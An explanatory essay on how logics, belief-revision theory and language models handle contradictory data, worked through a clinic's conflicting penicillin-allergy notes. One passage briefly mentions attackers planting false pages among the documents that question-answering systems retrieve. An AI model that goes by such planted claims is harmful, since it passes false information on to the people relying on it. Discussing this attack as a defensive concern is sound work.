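# How learning systems should represent and revise beliefs drawn from inconsistent data

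## What makes data inconsistent, and why does it matter to a system that learns?

A body of data is inconsistent when it contains, or implies, both a claim and the denial of that claim. Large collections are often inconsistent because clerks mistype entries, companies merge databases, and web pages go stale. Some contradictions survive any clean-up because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out, no general algorithm exists for detecting logical falsehood. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the problem in language processing, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring back conflicting evidence.

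Any system that learns from inconsistent data needs a way to decide what to store, what to conclude and what to give up. Logicians, philosophers of belief and probability theorists have each worked out how an ideal reasoner should do this. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came out of a different tradition and have no built-in rule for contradictions, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how they handle contradictory facts.

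### Why sources disagree

The simplest cause is an honest mistake. One web page dates the release of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* to 4 April 2017 and another to 30 May, which was the date of the finale. The example comes from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, in which Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 search queries and had expert annotators label whether the results for each one disagreed and, if so, why. In this case the system should discard the wrong date. Agreement among independent sources is decent evidence of which date is wrong, because honest mistakes tend to differ from source to source.

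A deliberate falsehood, such as a forged notice recalling a good drug, can look identical to an honest error. But counting sources doesn't work against deceit, because anyone who can plant one page can plant fifty. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, describe adversaries who plant false pages among the documents that question-answering systems retrieve. A system therefore has to judge a claim by where it came from rather than by how often it appears. Cattan and colleagues put error and deceit into a single category, misinformation, and their annotators found only five cases of it among the 458 queries, probably because search engines rank such pages low. That is too few cases to learn much about either error or deceit.

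Two conflicting claims can both be correct if they date from different times. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a page from 2024 and a page from late 2026 can correctly name different champions. A system should use the newer page to answer a question about the current champions, but keep the older claim with its date because it is still the right answer to a question about 2024.

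Other inconsistencies are disputes that checking dates or correcting errors won't settle. For example, some small studies found that people with diabetes who fasted lost weight and needed less insulin, while other guidance warns diabetics against fasting. Cattan and colleagues would have a system present the competing views neutrally, since choosing one would hide the state of the evidence from the person asking.

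Ambiguity produces apparent contradictions. In Liu and Roth's example, George Washington was the first president of the United States, and George Washington was a jazz trombonist born in 1907. These are two men with the same name, so the system can keep both beliefs, but it has to represent the men separately. Cattan and colleagues found a similar problem with the question of when Toyota "first came". Search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A system that keeps only the snippets loses the context it needs to resolve the apparent contradiction.

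Other schemes classify inconsistencies slightly differently. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add faulty inference and granularity. In faulty inference, two chains of reasoning about the same patient end in different diagnoses, and one contains a bad step. In granularity, one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific germ behind it. They want a single correct answer for misinformation, faulty inference and change over time, and a balanced summary for ambiguity, granularity and differences of perspective.

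Learning systems handle conflicting data better when they know the cause of the conflict, but the cause is hard to identify. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that telling a language model which type of conflict it faces raises the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points. Yet the best system they tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the type correctly for only 70% of queries. They also tested cheaper models that return a probability for each category instead of writing text, and found that publication dates played no measurable role in those models' classifications. This is odd, because a date often distinguishes an outdated page from a wrong one.

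### A patient with two records

A small medical example makes the problem precise. A clinic's notes on one patient contain four sentences:

- A: the patient is allergic to penicillin.
- not-A: the patient is not allergic to penicillin.
- A→E: if the patient is allergic to penicillin, give erythromycin (a different antibiotic).
- B: the patient's blood group is O.

The prescribing rule is a simplification. Under HSC Business Services Organisation's *Antibiotic Decision Pathway* (2026), a guide for pharmacists in Northern Ireland treating sore throats, a patient with a penicillin allergy gets erythromycin if pregnant and clarithromycin otherwise. The contradiction is ordinary. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new records of 197 patients a year after a children's research hospital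 changed its software, and found mismatched drug allergies for 72 of them. Three patients had regained a penicillin allergy label that doctors had removed, and three had wrongly lost one.

The sentences A and not-A do not show how the contradiction between them arose. If a medical record says both that a patient is allergic to a drug and that he is not, a nurse may have ticked the wrong box. The patient may have reacted as a child and tested negative at forty. Two doctors may have read the same rash differently, or one of them may have written "allergy" for an upset stomach. The patient may even have invented the reaction to get another drug. Each cause calls for a different correction, and a system that stores only the two sentences has lost the information it needs to choose one.

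### What a contradiction does to classical logic

A set of sentences is *consistent* if all of them are true in some possible situation. A sentence is a *logical consequence* of a set if it is true in every situation where all the sentences in the set are true. For instance, E is a logical consequence of A and A→E together. The four clinic sentences are inconsistent because A and not-A cannot both be true in the same situation.

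Suppose X is the sentence "the patient's blood group is AB". No note mentions AB, and nobody has questioned the blood group. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of most computing, still derives X from the notes:

| Step | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | first note |
| 2 | not-A | second note |
| 3 | A or X | from step 1, by disjunction introduction |
| 4 | X | from steps 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism |

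*Disjunction introduction* is the rule that a true sentence stays true when someone adds "or" and any other sentence to it. *Disjunctive syllogism* is the rule that if at least one of two sentences is true, and the first is false, the second must be true. Both look harmless, and people use the second constantly, for example when they rule out places while searching for lost keys. But X can be any sentence, so the same proof works for "the patient needs no treatment" and for "the patient needs surgery today". A contradiction therefore entails every sentence, a result that logicians call *explosion*. William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, but explosion became part of the standard account of logic only in the late nineteenth, when logic became mathematical.

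The definition of classical consequence also directly implies that inconsistent notes entail every statement. A statement X follows from the notes if no situation makes all the notes true and X false. If no situation makes all the notes true, this condition holds for any X. *Paraconsistent* logics, which avoid this explosion, therefore have to change the inference rules or the notion of a situation.

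The damage from explosion depends on what the system counts as its beliefs. The standard theory of belief change works with a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. Nobody could write one out, since even the single sentence A implies "A or X" for every X in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) follows the philosopher Isaac Levi in treating a belief set as everything someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have ever thought of it. A *belief base* contains only the sentences that someone explicitly holds, such as the four clinic notes, and the system works out their consequences when needed.

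The choice between belief bases and belief sets matters a great deal when data are contradictory, though it seems like bookkeeping when they are consistent. By explosion, every inconsistent base generates the same belief set, which contains every sentence in the language. A clinic with one contradictory allergy note therefore has the same belief set as a clinic whose records are all contradictory. Their belief bases still differ, and in the example, B remains in the base as a separate entry that no other entry disputes.

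Both notions treat belief as all or nothing. A *credence* is instead a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who is more confident that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that it has more people than Budapest. If credences obey the laws of probability, the credences in A and not-A must add up to 1, so a reasoner cannot be certain of both. The two notes then become evidence that raises or lowers the credence in A. According to HSC Business Services Organisation, nine in ten patients labelled allergic to penicillin are not allergic, so a doctor who knows only the label should have a credence in A of about 0.1.

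### How a language model stores a fact

A database stores A in a table row, where a clerk can find it, check who entered it and when, and delete it. Language models work differently enough that comparing them with databases requires some background.

A *language model* is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of Hungary is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Budapest". To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is the *prompt*, which may include a question, instructions and documents that a search engine has fetched.

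The model calculates the probabilities using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The calculation runs through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the text, modifies it and passes it on. Inside a layer, components called *attention heads* move information from one token's list to another's, so the list for "is" can include information about Hungary. *Pretraining* sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to make the actual next token in a vast body of text more probable. Alibaba reportedly pretrained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. *Finetuning* continues the process on a smaller, chosen collection, such as a clinic's notes.

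A model finetuned on the notes has no row for A. Training on that note slightly shifted a great many weights, which also help produce answers about other patients and subjects. The note's author and date may have left no usable trace. To find the fact, a person has to prompt the model and look at the output, or study the numbers that pass between its layers, because the weights can't be read like a table.

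One advantage of this arrangement is that a contradiction in the training data does not commit the model to every sentence in the language, because next-token prediction does not apply disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism to stored sentences. Instead, the model gives some probability to each answer. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on invented biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had two biographies that differed on a single point, such as which university they attended. When the researchers prompted one of these models, GPT-2 XL, for the disputed detail, it spread its probability over competing answers. A copy trained on one biography per person gave nearly all its probability to one answer.

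Problems arise when the software turns those probabilities into words. Suppose the clinic's model gives 0.55 to "erythromycin" and 0.40 to "penicillin" as the drug to prescribe. If the software always picks the likeliest token, it will print "erythromycin" every time, with no hint that the alternative came close. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will print "penicillin" in about two runs out of five, for a patient who may be allergic to it. People would notice that a database was broken if it answered yes to every query. They are less likely to notice a problem with the model's answer, which reads just as fluently when the choice was close or would change on another run.

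When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the wording of the request alone can change which of the two the model's answer follows. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Rephrasing the request changed how often a model returned the capital it had learned in training, by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B (the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 80). The 95-point difference was between a plain question and a sentence-completion prompt that began with "Of course".

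### Where the two claims can meet

Xu and colleagues classify these conflicts by where the contradictory claims are. Their scheme, now common in the field, distinguishes between information in the prompt and *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model can answer from its weights alone.

| Kind of conflict | Where the claims are | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory | one in the prompt, one in the weights | the model learned A in finetuning; today's prompt includes a note with not-A |
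| Inter-context | both in the prompt | a doctor pastes both notes into one prompt |
| Intra-memory | both in the weights | both notes were in the finetuning data |

In context-memory conflicts, a model should not always trust the prompt or always trust its weights. A prompt that reports the result of the 2026 World Cup final should override what the model learned in 2024, but a prompt into which an attacker has slipped a false claim should not. Intra-memory conflict is harder to spot because neither claim is visible. It shows up when a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. Xu and colleagues trace it partly to contradictory training data and partly to attempts to correct a model by editing what it has learned, which can leave both old and new versions of a fact in the weights.

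Before measuring a conflict that involves a model's weights, researchers need to establish what the weights contain. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, treats a model's answer to the question alone as its parametric knowledge. When Fouilhé and colleagues ran this kind of check by asking who wrote certain books, without supplying any false claim, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models got none right. If one of these models then repeats a false author from the prompt, it has not overridden anything it had learned.

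Asking one question in one wording is still a weak test, because wording can change the output so much. A stricter working definition of "belief" requires a model's answers to stay consistent across different wordings and across different tasks that depend on the claim. Philosophers dispute whether even that would amount to belief as people have it, but experimenters can test for it. The clinic's model believes A by this standard if it reports the allergy however a doctor phrases the question, chooses erythromycin when it drafts a prescription, and includes a warning about penicillin in a referral letter. If it reports the allergy but then drafts a prescription for penicillin, it does not believe A.

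## How can a logic draw useful conclusions from contradictory premises?

The proof of blood group AB from the clinic's notes used only disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism. A logician who wants to keep contradictory notes and avoid that conclusion has two main options. One is to give up disjunctive syllogism, at least for disputed sentences. The other is to keep every classical rule but apply the rules only to consistent selections of notes. Both options stop the explosion, but they differ in how much ordinary reasoning they preserve. E, the clinic's instruction to give erythromycin, is a good test case.

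### Four values for what sources have told a computer

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions by deduction from its database. The people who enter its data make mistakes and leave things out, so Belnap wanted a logic in which a contradiction about one subject would not spoil the answers about others. The formal system already existed as *first-degree entailment* (FDE), which Omori and Wansing (2017) trace to Belnap's unpublished doctoral dissertation of the late 1950s. J. Michael Dunn had also worked out a semantics for it, which is why logicians often call it Belnap-Dunn logic. According to Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics*, the new part of Belnap's paper was its interpretation of the truth values as describing what the computer's sources have told it, which may differ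 from how the world is.

For each simple sentence the computer keeps two independent marks. One shows that some source has asserted the sentence, and the other shows that some source has denied it. The possible combinations give four values:

| Value | Asserted? | Denied? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | B, the patient's blood group is O |
| false | no | yes | "the patient smokes", if the only note on smoking denies it |
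| both (a *glut*) | yes | yes | A, the patient is allergic to penicillin |
| neither (a *gap*) | no | no | X, the patient's blood group is AB |

The computer works out the marks for longer sentences from the marks for their parts. "Not" swaps assertion and denial, so it turns true into false and leaves both and neither as they were. An "and" sentence counts as asserted if the sources have asserted both parts, and as denied if they have denied at least one. An "or" sentence counts as asserted if they have asserted at least one part, and as denied only if they have denied both. This gives the following table for "and":

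| and | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

The table for "or" is:

| or | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
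| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

The odd entries in the table combine "both" with "neither". Take "the patient is allergic to penicillin and has blood group AB", where sources have both asserted and denied the allergy, and none has asserted or denied the blood group. The whole sentence counts as denied because a source has denied the allergy. It doesn't count as asserted because no source has asserted the blood group, so its value is false. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which uses this table to combine conflicting information, describes the result as pessimistic. Its authors verified the table's algebra with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

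A *valuation* gives each simple sentence one of the four values. A sentence is "at least true" if its value is *true* or *both*. In FDE, a conclusion follows from some premises if every valuation that makes all the premises at least true also makes the conclusion at least true. FDE has no arrow of its own, so for now A→E can stand for "not-A or E", as it does in classical logic.

B follows from the clinic's notes because it is one of them, so any valuation that makes every note at least true makes B at least true. X does not follow. Suppose A is both true and false, B and E are true, and X is false. Then A and not-A are gluts, and "not-A or E" and B are true, so every note is at least true but X is false.

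The same valuation shows which step fails in the proof of explosion. The step that introduced "A or X" was fine, because "A or X" has the value both. Disjunctive syllogism fails because it uses not-A to rule out A and so infer X. A source has denied A, but the assertion of A is still recorded, and it is the only support for "A or X".

*Non-distributive relatives of ETL and NFL* (2024) describes Exactly True Logic, a variant that requires premises to be true and not also false. This restores disjunctive syllogism but doesn't help the clinic. No valuation makes A and not-A exactly true together, so every sentence follows from the notes again.

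FDE's marks hold little information. Before anyone writes about allergies, A has the value neither. The first note makes it true, the contradicting note makes it both, and A keeps that value even if ninety more people assert it. The computer therefore can't distinguish an even split between two specialists from one typing error that ninety colleagues have contradicted. It also has trouble recording a note such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin or to latex", since the note doesn't justify marking either allergy on its own. Belnap solved this by letting the computer store several alternative sets of marks, one for each way the note could be true.

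Contradictions cause more trouble when computers report them to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* considers a server that hears from one computer that a sentence is true only, and from another that it is both true and false. Four values cannot record that pair of reports. Martins and colleagues model linked databases that use different logics, where a database that has no value for gluts reads another database's "both" as false. If the clinic sent its glut about A to a pharmacy with such a database, the pharmacy would read "not allergic". If the clinic had instead stored the claim as "the patient can take penicillin", the pharmacy would read the same conflict as "cannot take penicillin", so the patient's safety would depend on how a clerk phrased the entry.

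### Priest's LP and the missing prescription

The philosopher Graham Priest's *logic of paradox*, or LP, published in 1979, uses the same tables without the value neither, so every sentence is true, false or both. Consequence works as in FDE. Removing the value neither restores some classical principles. "A or not-A" is always at least true in LP, and so is every other theorem of classical logic. In FDE, as *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) points out, no sentence is at least true on every valuation, because a valuation can give every sentence the value neither.

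What LP loses is inferences, and one of them is the clinic's prescription. Let A be both and E false:

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| A | both |
| not-A | both |
| not-A or E | both |
| E | false |

The patient's allergy (A) and the prescribing rule ("not-A or E") are each at least true, but the instruction to give erythromycin (E) is false, so E does not follow from them. This inference is another form of disjunctive syllogism, and the same valuation is a counterexample to it in FDE.

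A doctor might accept that result, since E depends on a disputed claim. But LP also blocks the same step for undisputed claims. Suppose the file also contains two notes about the patient's last tetanus injection. One records that it was given at the hospital or at a family doctor's surgery (H or G), and the other that it was not given at the hospital (not-H). Anyone would conclude that it was given at the surgery, but LP doesn't allow this because the notes don't rule out H being a glut, even though neither asserts H.

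One repair is to use a stronger arrow. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) describes a version of LP in which A→E is true when A is false and otherwise has the same value as E. If A is both true and false and E is only false, A→E is now false, so this case is no longer a counterexample to inferring E from A and A→E. But suppose the clinic also has the rule "if the patient is not allergic, give penicillin". When A is both true and false, so is not-A, and the instruction to give penicillin follows too. The stronger arrow applies a rule whenever its condition has any support, so when a condition is disputed, it applies the rules for both sides.

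### Assuming as few contradictions as possible

Priest's own remedy, in *Minimally inconsistent LP* (1991), is to leave the arrow alone and take consistency as a default, assuming that sentences are free of conflict unless the premises force one. He compares valuations by their gluts. One valuation is less inconsistent than another if the simple sentences that are gluts in the first form a proper subset of those that are gluts in the second. A valuation of the premises is *minimally inconsistent* if it makes them at least true and no valuation that is less inconsistent also does. A conclusion follows if it is at least true on all the minimally inconsistent valuations of the premises.

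The tetanus case shows how this works:

1. The file contains A and not-A, so every LP valuation of the file makes A a glut.
2. Nothing in the file forces a second glut. On the minimally inconsistent valuations, A is therefore the only one.
3. H is not a glut and not-H is at least true, so H is false.
4. "H or G" is at least true and H is false, so G must be true.

The clinic can conclude that the injection took place at the surgery. E still doesn't follow, because the valuation that makes A both true and false, and E just false, has no glut except A, so it is as consistent as the file allows. X doesn't follow either. The logic restores disjunctive syllogism where the premises don't conflict and leaves the disputed prescription open, roughly as a careful doctor would.

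Conclusions of this sort are provisional. If somebody adds a note that the injection was at the hospital, H becomes a glut and G no longer follows. Logicians call such a logic *nonmonotonic* because adding premises can remove conclusions. The logician Diderik Batens built a family of *adaptive logics* in which conclusions can also be withdrawn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reasoner using these logics may apply disjunctive syllogism on the condition that a certain sentence is not contradictory. If later steps derive the contradiction, the reasoner withdraws the line. This can happen even without a new premise, because a contradiction may take many steps to find.

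Priest proved that if LP does not derive every sentence from a theory, minimally inconsistent LP doesn't either. In *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, Beall (2012) objects that this only rules out deriving every sentence, and that the logic can still lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose an auditor reports only that either the patient is both allergic and not allergic according to the file, or the patient has diabetes. The minimally inconsistent valuations contain no gluts, so the first half of the report is false on them and the logic concludes that the patient has diabetes. If the file does contain the contradiction and the patient does not have diabetes, the report is true but the conclusion is false. LP would not have drawn that conclusion.

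Golan (2023), in *A Simple Sequent System for Minimally Inconsistent LP*, gives the logic its own proof rules and uses them to answer Beall. A proof starts with information about which simple sentences are gluts, which has to come from knowledge of the subject because logic alone can't supply it. If A is among the gluts, we can no longer infer diabetes. This is a fair reply to someone who already knows where the contradictions are, but a clinic with a reliable list of them would have much less need for a default.

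*Multiple-Conclusion LP and Default Classicality* (Beall 2011) takes another approach, keeping LP's ordinary consequence relation and letting an argument have several conclusions. From "H or G" and not-H, LP does support the claim that either G is true or H is a glut, but it doesn't settle which. A person with good reason to think H isn't a glut can then conclude G, making the extra assumption explicit. Beall's objection is most serious for Priest's claim that the default logic could serve for all reasoning. A database can use defaults that sometimes fail, provided it marks them as defaults.

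### Marking the sentences that behave classically

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa took a different approach in a 1963 dissertation. In his systems, a reasoner can state in the logic's own language that a sentence is "well behaved", and classical reasoning then applies to that sentence alone. In the system C₁, "A is well behaved" abbreviates "not (A and not-A)", according to *Towards an efficient prover for the C1 paraconsistent logic* (2012).

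The abbreviation would be useless in LP, where "not (A and not-A)" is at least true even when A is a glut. C₁ avoids this problem by weakening negation. If A is false, not-A must be true, but if A is true, not-A may be either true or false. As a result, "not (A and not-A)" can be false.

Later *logics of formal inconsistency* generalise this and often give the job to a separate operator, written ∘. They satisfy two conditions:

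- A and not-A together do not entail every sentence.
- ∘A, A and not-A together do entail every sentence.

If the clinic adds ∘H to its tetanus notes, it can prove G by cases. Either H or G is true. If G is true, the proof is done. If H is true, then H, not-H and ∘H together entail every sentence, including G. G follows either way, so disjunctive syllogism works for H but still not for A.

Priest's default and a logic of formal inconsistency give different results if someone later adds H to the file. Under minimally inconsistent LP, the clinic loses only the conclusion G. Under a logic of formal inconsistency, the file now contains ∘H, H and not-H, so it explodes. This can be useful, because a contradiction in a sentence that somebody has vouched for shows that something is wrong with the vouching, and software could stop and report it before drawing any more conclusions. But if the clinic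 put ∘ on every sentence, it would be using classical logic again.

Coniglio and Rodrigues (2022), in *On six-valued logics of evidence and truth expanding Belnap-Dunn four-valued logic*, read ∘A to mean that the information about A is reliable, whether positive or negative. They add "reliably true" and "reliably false" to FDE's four values, which distinguishes a claim that nobody has denied from one that somebody has checked. Martins and colleagues compare the operator to certification by an authorized user.

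Certification doesn't remove either allergy note from the record, though. Suppose a specialist tests the patient and finds no allergy. If the clinic adds ∘A while both notes are still on file, every sentence follows. Someone has to remove A first, because the logic has no operation for deleting a note.

### Keeping classical logic and splitting the premises

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed keeping classical logic and restricting its premises. Their method looks for *maximal consistent subsets*. These are consistent selections of premises to which nobody could add another of the premises without creating a contradiction. The clinic's four notes have two:

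- {A, A→E, B}
- {not-A, A→E, B}

A bold reasoner accepts whatever follows classically from at least one of the subsets. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. An even more cautious reasoner uses only the uncontested notes, those that belong to every subset, which here are A→E and B. The table compares these policies with LP.

| Sentence | FDE, LP and minimally inconsistent LP | LP with the stronger arrow | Some subset | Every subset | Uncontested notes |
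|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| not-A | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A and not-A | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X | no | no | no | no | no |

In all five columns, the undisputed blood group follows from the premises and the unmentioned one does not. The columns differ on the allergy and the prescription.

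Bold reasoning can draw conclusions that rely on incompatible premises. If the file again includes the rule that a patient without the allergy should get penicillin, one subset supports erythromycin and the other penicillin, but no subset supports both. A doctor who asked about each drug separately would get approval for both, though each approval depends on rejecting the evidence for the other.

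With this pair of rules, the cautious policy, which keeps classical logic, loses less than LP, which changes it. Every subset implies that the patient should get either erythromycin or penicillin, so the reasoner can conclude this. LP can't reach that conclusion if it reads the rules as "or" sentences. When A is both true and false, each rule is at least true whatever the right treatment is, so both instructions could be false.

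The two cautious policies agree on the clinic's original four notes, but they can give different results when a note contains several claims. For example, one doctor might write "allergic to penicillin and asthmatic" and another "not allergic to penicillin, but asthmatic". Each maximal consistent subset contains one of these notes, so the asthma follows from every subset. But the notes contradict each other, so a system that uses only uncontested notes discards both and loses the asthma, even though both doctors reported it. Splitting each note into two entries would prevent this loss. FDE keeps the asthma in either format, because an "and" sentence is at least true only if both its parts are.

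A bold reasoner can at least keep track of which notes support which conclusion. *Paradeduction in Axiomatic Formal Systems* (de Souza, Costa-Leite and Dias, 2017) defines proofs in which each line lists the premises it depends on. A step can combine lines only if their premises are consistent together. In the clinic example, E depends on {A, A→E} and not-A depends on {not-A}. These premises are inconsistent together, so no step can combine the two lines into "not allergic, and give erythromycin". The construction also works for logics other than classical logic. A doctor can check the premises listed for the prescription and see that they include the disputed allergy.

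The logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings proposed a stricter test, known as *forcing*. It first finds the smallest number of consistent groups that the premises can be divided into, which is two for the clinic. A conclusion passes if it follows from at least one group in every division into that many groups. A and not-A both pass, because every division puts each of them in some group. E fails, because a division could put A in one group and the rule A→E in the other. Forcing therefore keeps the individual notes and drops conclusions that depend on how the notes are grouped.

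Scientists have informally worked with inconsistent premises in a similar way. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbit without losing energy, but the model also relies on Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons radiate energy. De Souza and colleagues describe physicists as splitting the theory into consistent parts in their calculations. For cases where the parts must share results, Bryson Brown and Graham Priest developed a method called *chunk and permeate*, which allows only specified kinds of sentence to pass from one part to another.

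### Repairing a database

Database researchers use a policy much like the cautious one. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki defined a *repair* of an inconsistent database as a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible. A *consistent answer* to a query is one that holds in every repair.

Suppose the clinic's software requires exactly one allergy status per patient, but the table has two rows for this patient, one positive and one negative. Each repair deletes one of the rows. The blood group is O in both repairs, so "O" is a consistent answer, but the question about the penicillin allergy has none. The repairs in this example are the maximal consistent subsets of the rows, as in Rescher and Manor's method, except that the rule of one status per patient can't be dropped.

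The number of repairs grows very quickly with the number of clashes. If each of the 72 patients with mismatched allergies in Brinkman and colleagues' study had one pair of clashing rows, the database would have 2⁷² repairs, or about 4.7 billion trillion, which is too many for any software to go through one at a time.

Many queries can be answered without building a repair. To find the patients who are certainly allergic to penicillin, a program can look for those whose allergy rows all list penicillin. Other queries are much harder. Suppose one table gives each patient's most serious drug allergy, another gives each ward's default antibiotic, and both contain conflicting rows. The query asks whether, in every repair, at least one patient is allergic to at least one ward's default. The choices of which rows to keep interact, because the same drug can appear in many rows of both tables. This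 problem is *coNP-complete*, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Paraschos Koutris and Jef Wijsen later showed that, for a large class of queries on databases where each row should have a unique key, the form of the query alone determines whether it is easy or hard.

FDE takes less computation for data of this kind. Once the computer has marked the simple sentences, it can use the tables to find the value of a longer one in a single pass. FDE also distinguishes conflicting information from missing information. A system that reports only consistent answers returns the same blank for the penicillin allergy, where the notes conflict, as for a latex allergy that nobody has asked about. A doctor would search the records and perhaps order an allergy test in the first case, but would just ask the patient in the second.

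### Tolerating a contradiction without believing it

Nothing so far requires anyone to believe that the patient both is and isn't allergic. The view that some contradictions are true is called *dialetheism*, and Priest is its best-known defender. Its standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which dialetheists accept as both true and not true. If the sentence is true, then what it states is the case, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then that is what it states, so it is true.

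A paraconsistent logic specifies only which conclusions follow from which premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of paraconsistency. The weak form treats contradictions as human errors and the logic as a way to limit the harm they do, while the strong form holds that some true theories are inconsistent. Joseph Fulda accepts that every proposition is either true or false and never both, but he still uses Belnap's values in *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, where he assigns two-valued logic to reality and four-valued logic to beliefs about reality.

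Some philosophers suspect that the weak form leads to the strong one. To show that explosion is invalid, a logician has to describe a case where A and not-A hold and X does not, and a critic can ask how there could be such a case if no contradiction is ever true. In Belnap's interpretation, the case is a state of a database in which somebody has asserted A, somebody has denied it, and nobody has mentioned X. Such databases exist. This answer would not satisfy someone who thinks logic is only about preserving truth, but a clinic needs to know what its records support before it knows which of them are true.

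The two views also lead to different behaviour. A dialetheist accepts the liar sentence as a glut and sees nothing to fix, whereas the clinic still has to resolve a glut, because the patient either will or won't react to penicillin.

### Are these logics too weak?

Critics complain that paraconsistent logics give up too much. Beall calls LP "notoriously weak" while defending its use for paradoxes. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for automated theorem provers, calls FDE "Not very useful!" and notes that it has no conditional, so it can't express the claim that one sentence follows from another.

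Defenders often reply that classical logic remains correct wherever the information is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to Newtonian physics, which is accurate for medium-sized objects but fails at extremes, and recommends ordinary classical reasoning for paying taxes or solving a sudoku. This helps less with large databases, where nobody can be sure which parts are consistent. Minimally inconsistent LP and the operator ∘ are both meant to address this problem. The first assumes consistency by default, which may be wrong, while the second requires someone to certify each sentence as consistent.

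The defenders have a better argument, which rests on a mathematical result. Middelburg reports that any propositional logic that allows all the inferences of LP with the stronger arrow, and at least one more, is explosive. Anyone who wants fixed rules that apply to every sentence alike must therefore accept some weakness. Minimally inconsistent LP can allow more inferences without becoming explosive only because the extra ones are defaults, which new premises can cancel.

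The other common complaint is that these logics change the meaning of "not". In ordinary speech, saying that a patient is not allergic rules out that he is. Critics argue that if A and not-A can both hold, the word in front of A no longer means "not". The complaint is hard to answer for da Costa's systems, where the value of A doesn't determine the value of not-A. Middelburg, who is otherwise neutral, doubts that da Costa's negation forms the contrary of a sentence.

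FDE and LP are in a better position, because not-A is true in them exactly when A is false, and false exactly when A is true, as in classical logic. They drop a different assumption, that no sentence is both true and false. That assumption is plausible for the patient's body but plainly wrong for a record of what several people wrote about it. Middelburg notes that da Costa's systems can also define the stronger, classical "not" of A as not-A together with the statement that A is well behaved. A clinic could use the weak "not" for a line in somebody's notes and keep the classical one for the result of an allergy test.

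## Which beliefs should be given up when new information contradicts them?

A paraconsistent logic lets a clinic keep two contradictory allergy notes, but someone must decide which one to stop believing before writing the patient a prescription. Belief revision theory studies how to choose which belief to give up. It usually starts with a simpler case, in which an agent (a person or program that holds beliefs) has consistent beliefs and then learns something that contradicts them.

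Suppose the clinic's file contains only three beliefs: the patient isn't allergic to penicillin (not-A), an allergic patient should get erythromycin (A→E), and the patient's blood group is O (B). Then the patient reacts badly to a supervised dose of penicillin, and the clinic learns A. Most people would drop not-A, keep the blood group and prescribe erythromycin. Dropping not-A is easy to justify, but the other two steps are surprisingly hard to justify.

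### The AGM postulates

The standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences. They represented an agent's beliefs by a belief set, K. If Cn(S) stands for all the consequences of a set S, the theory has these operations:

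- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

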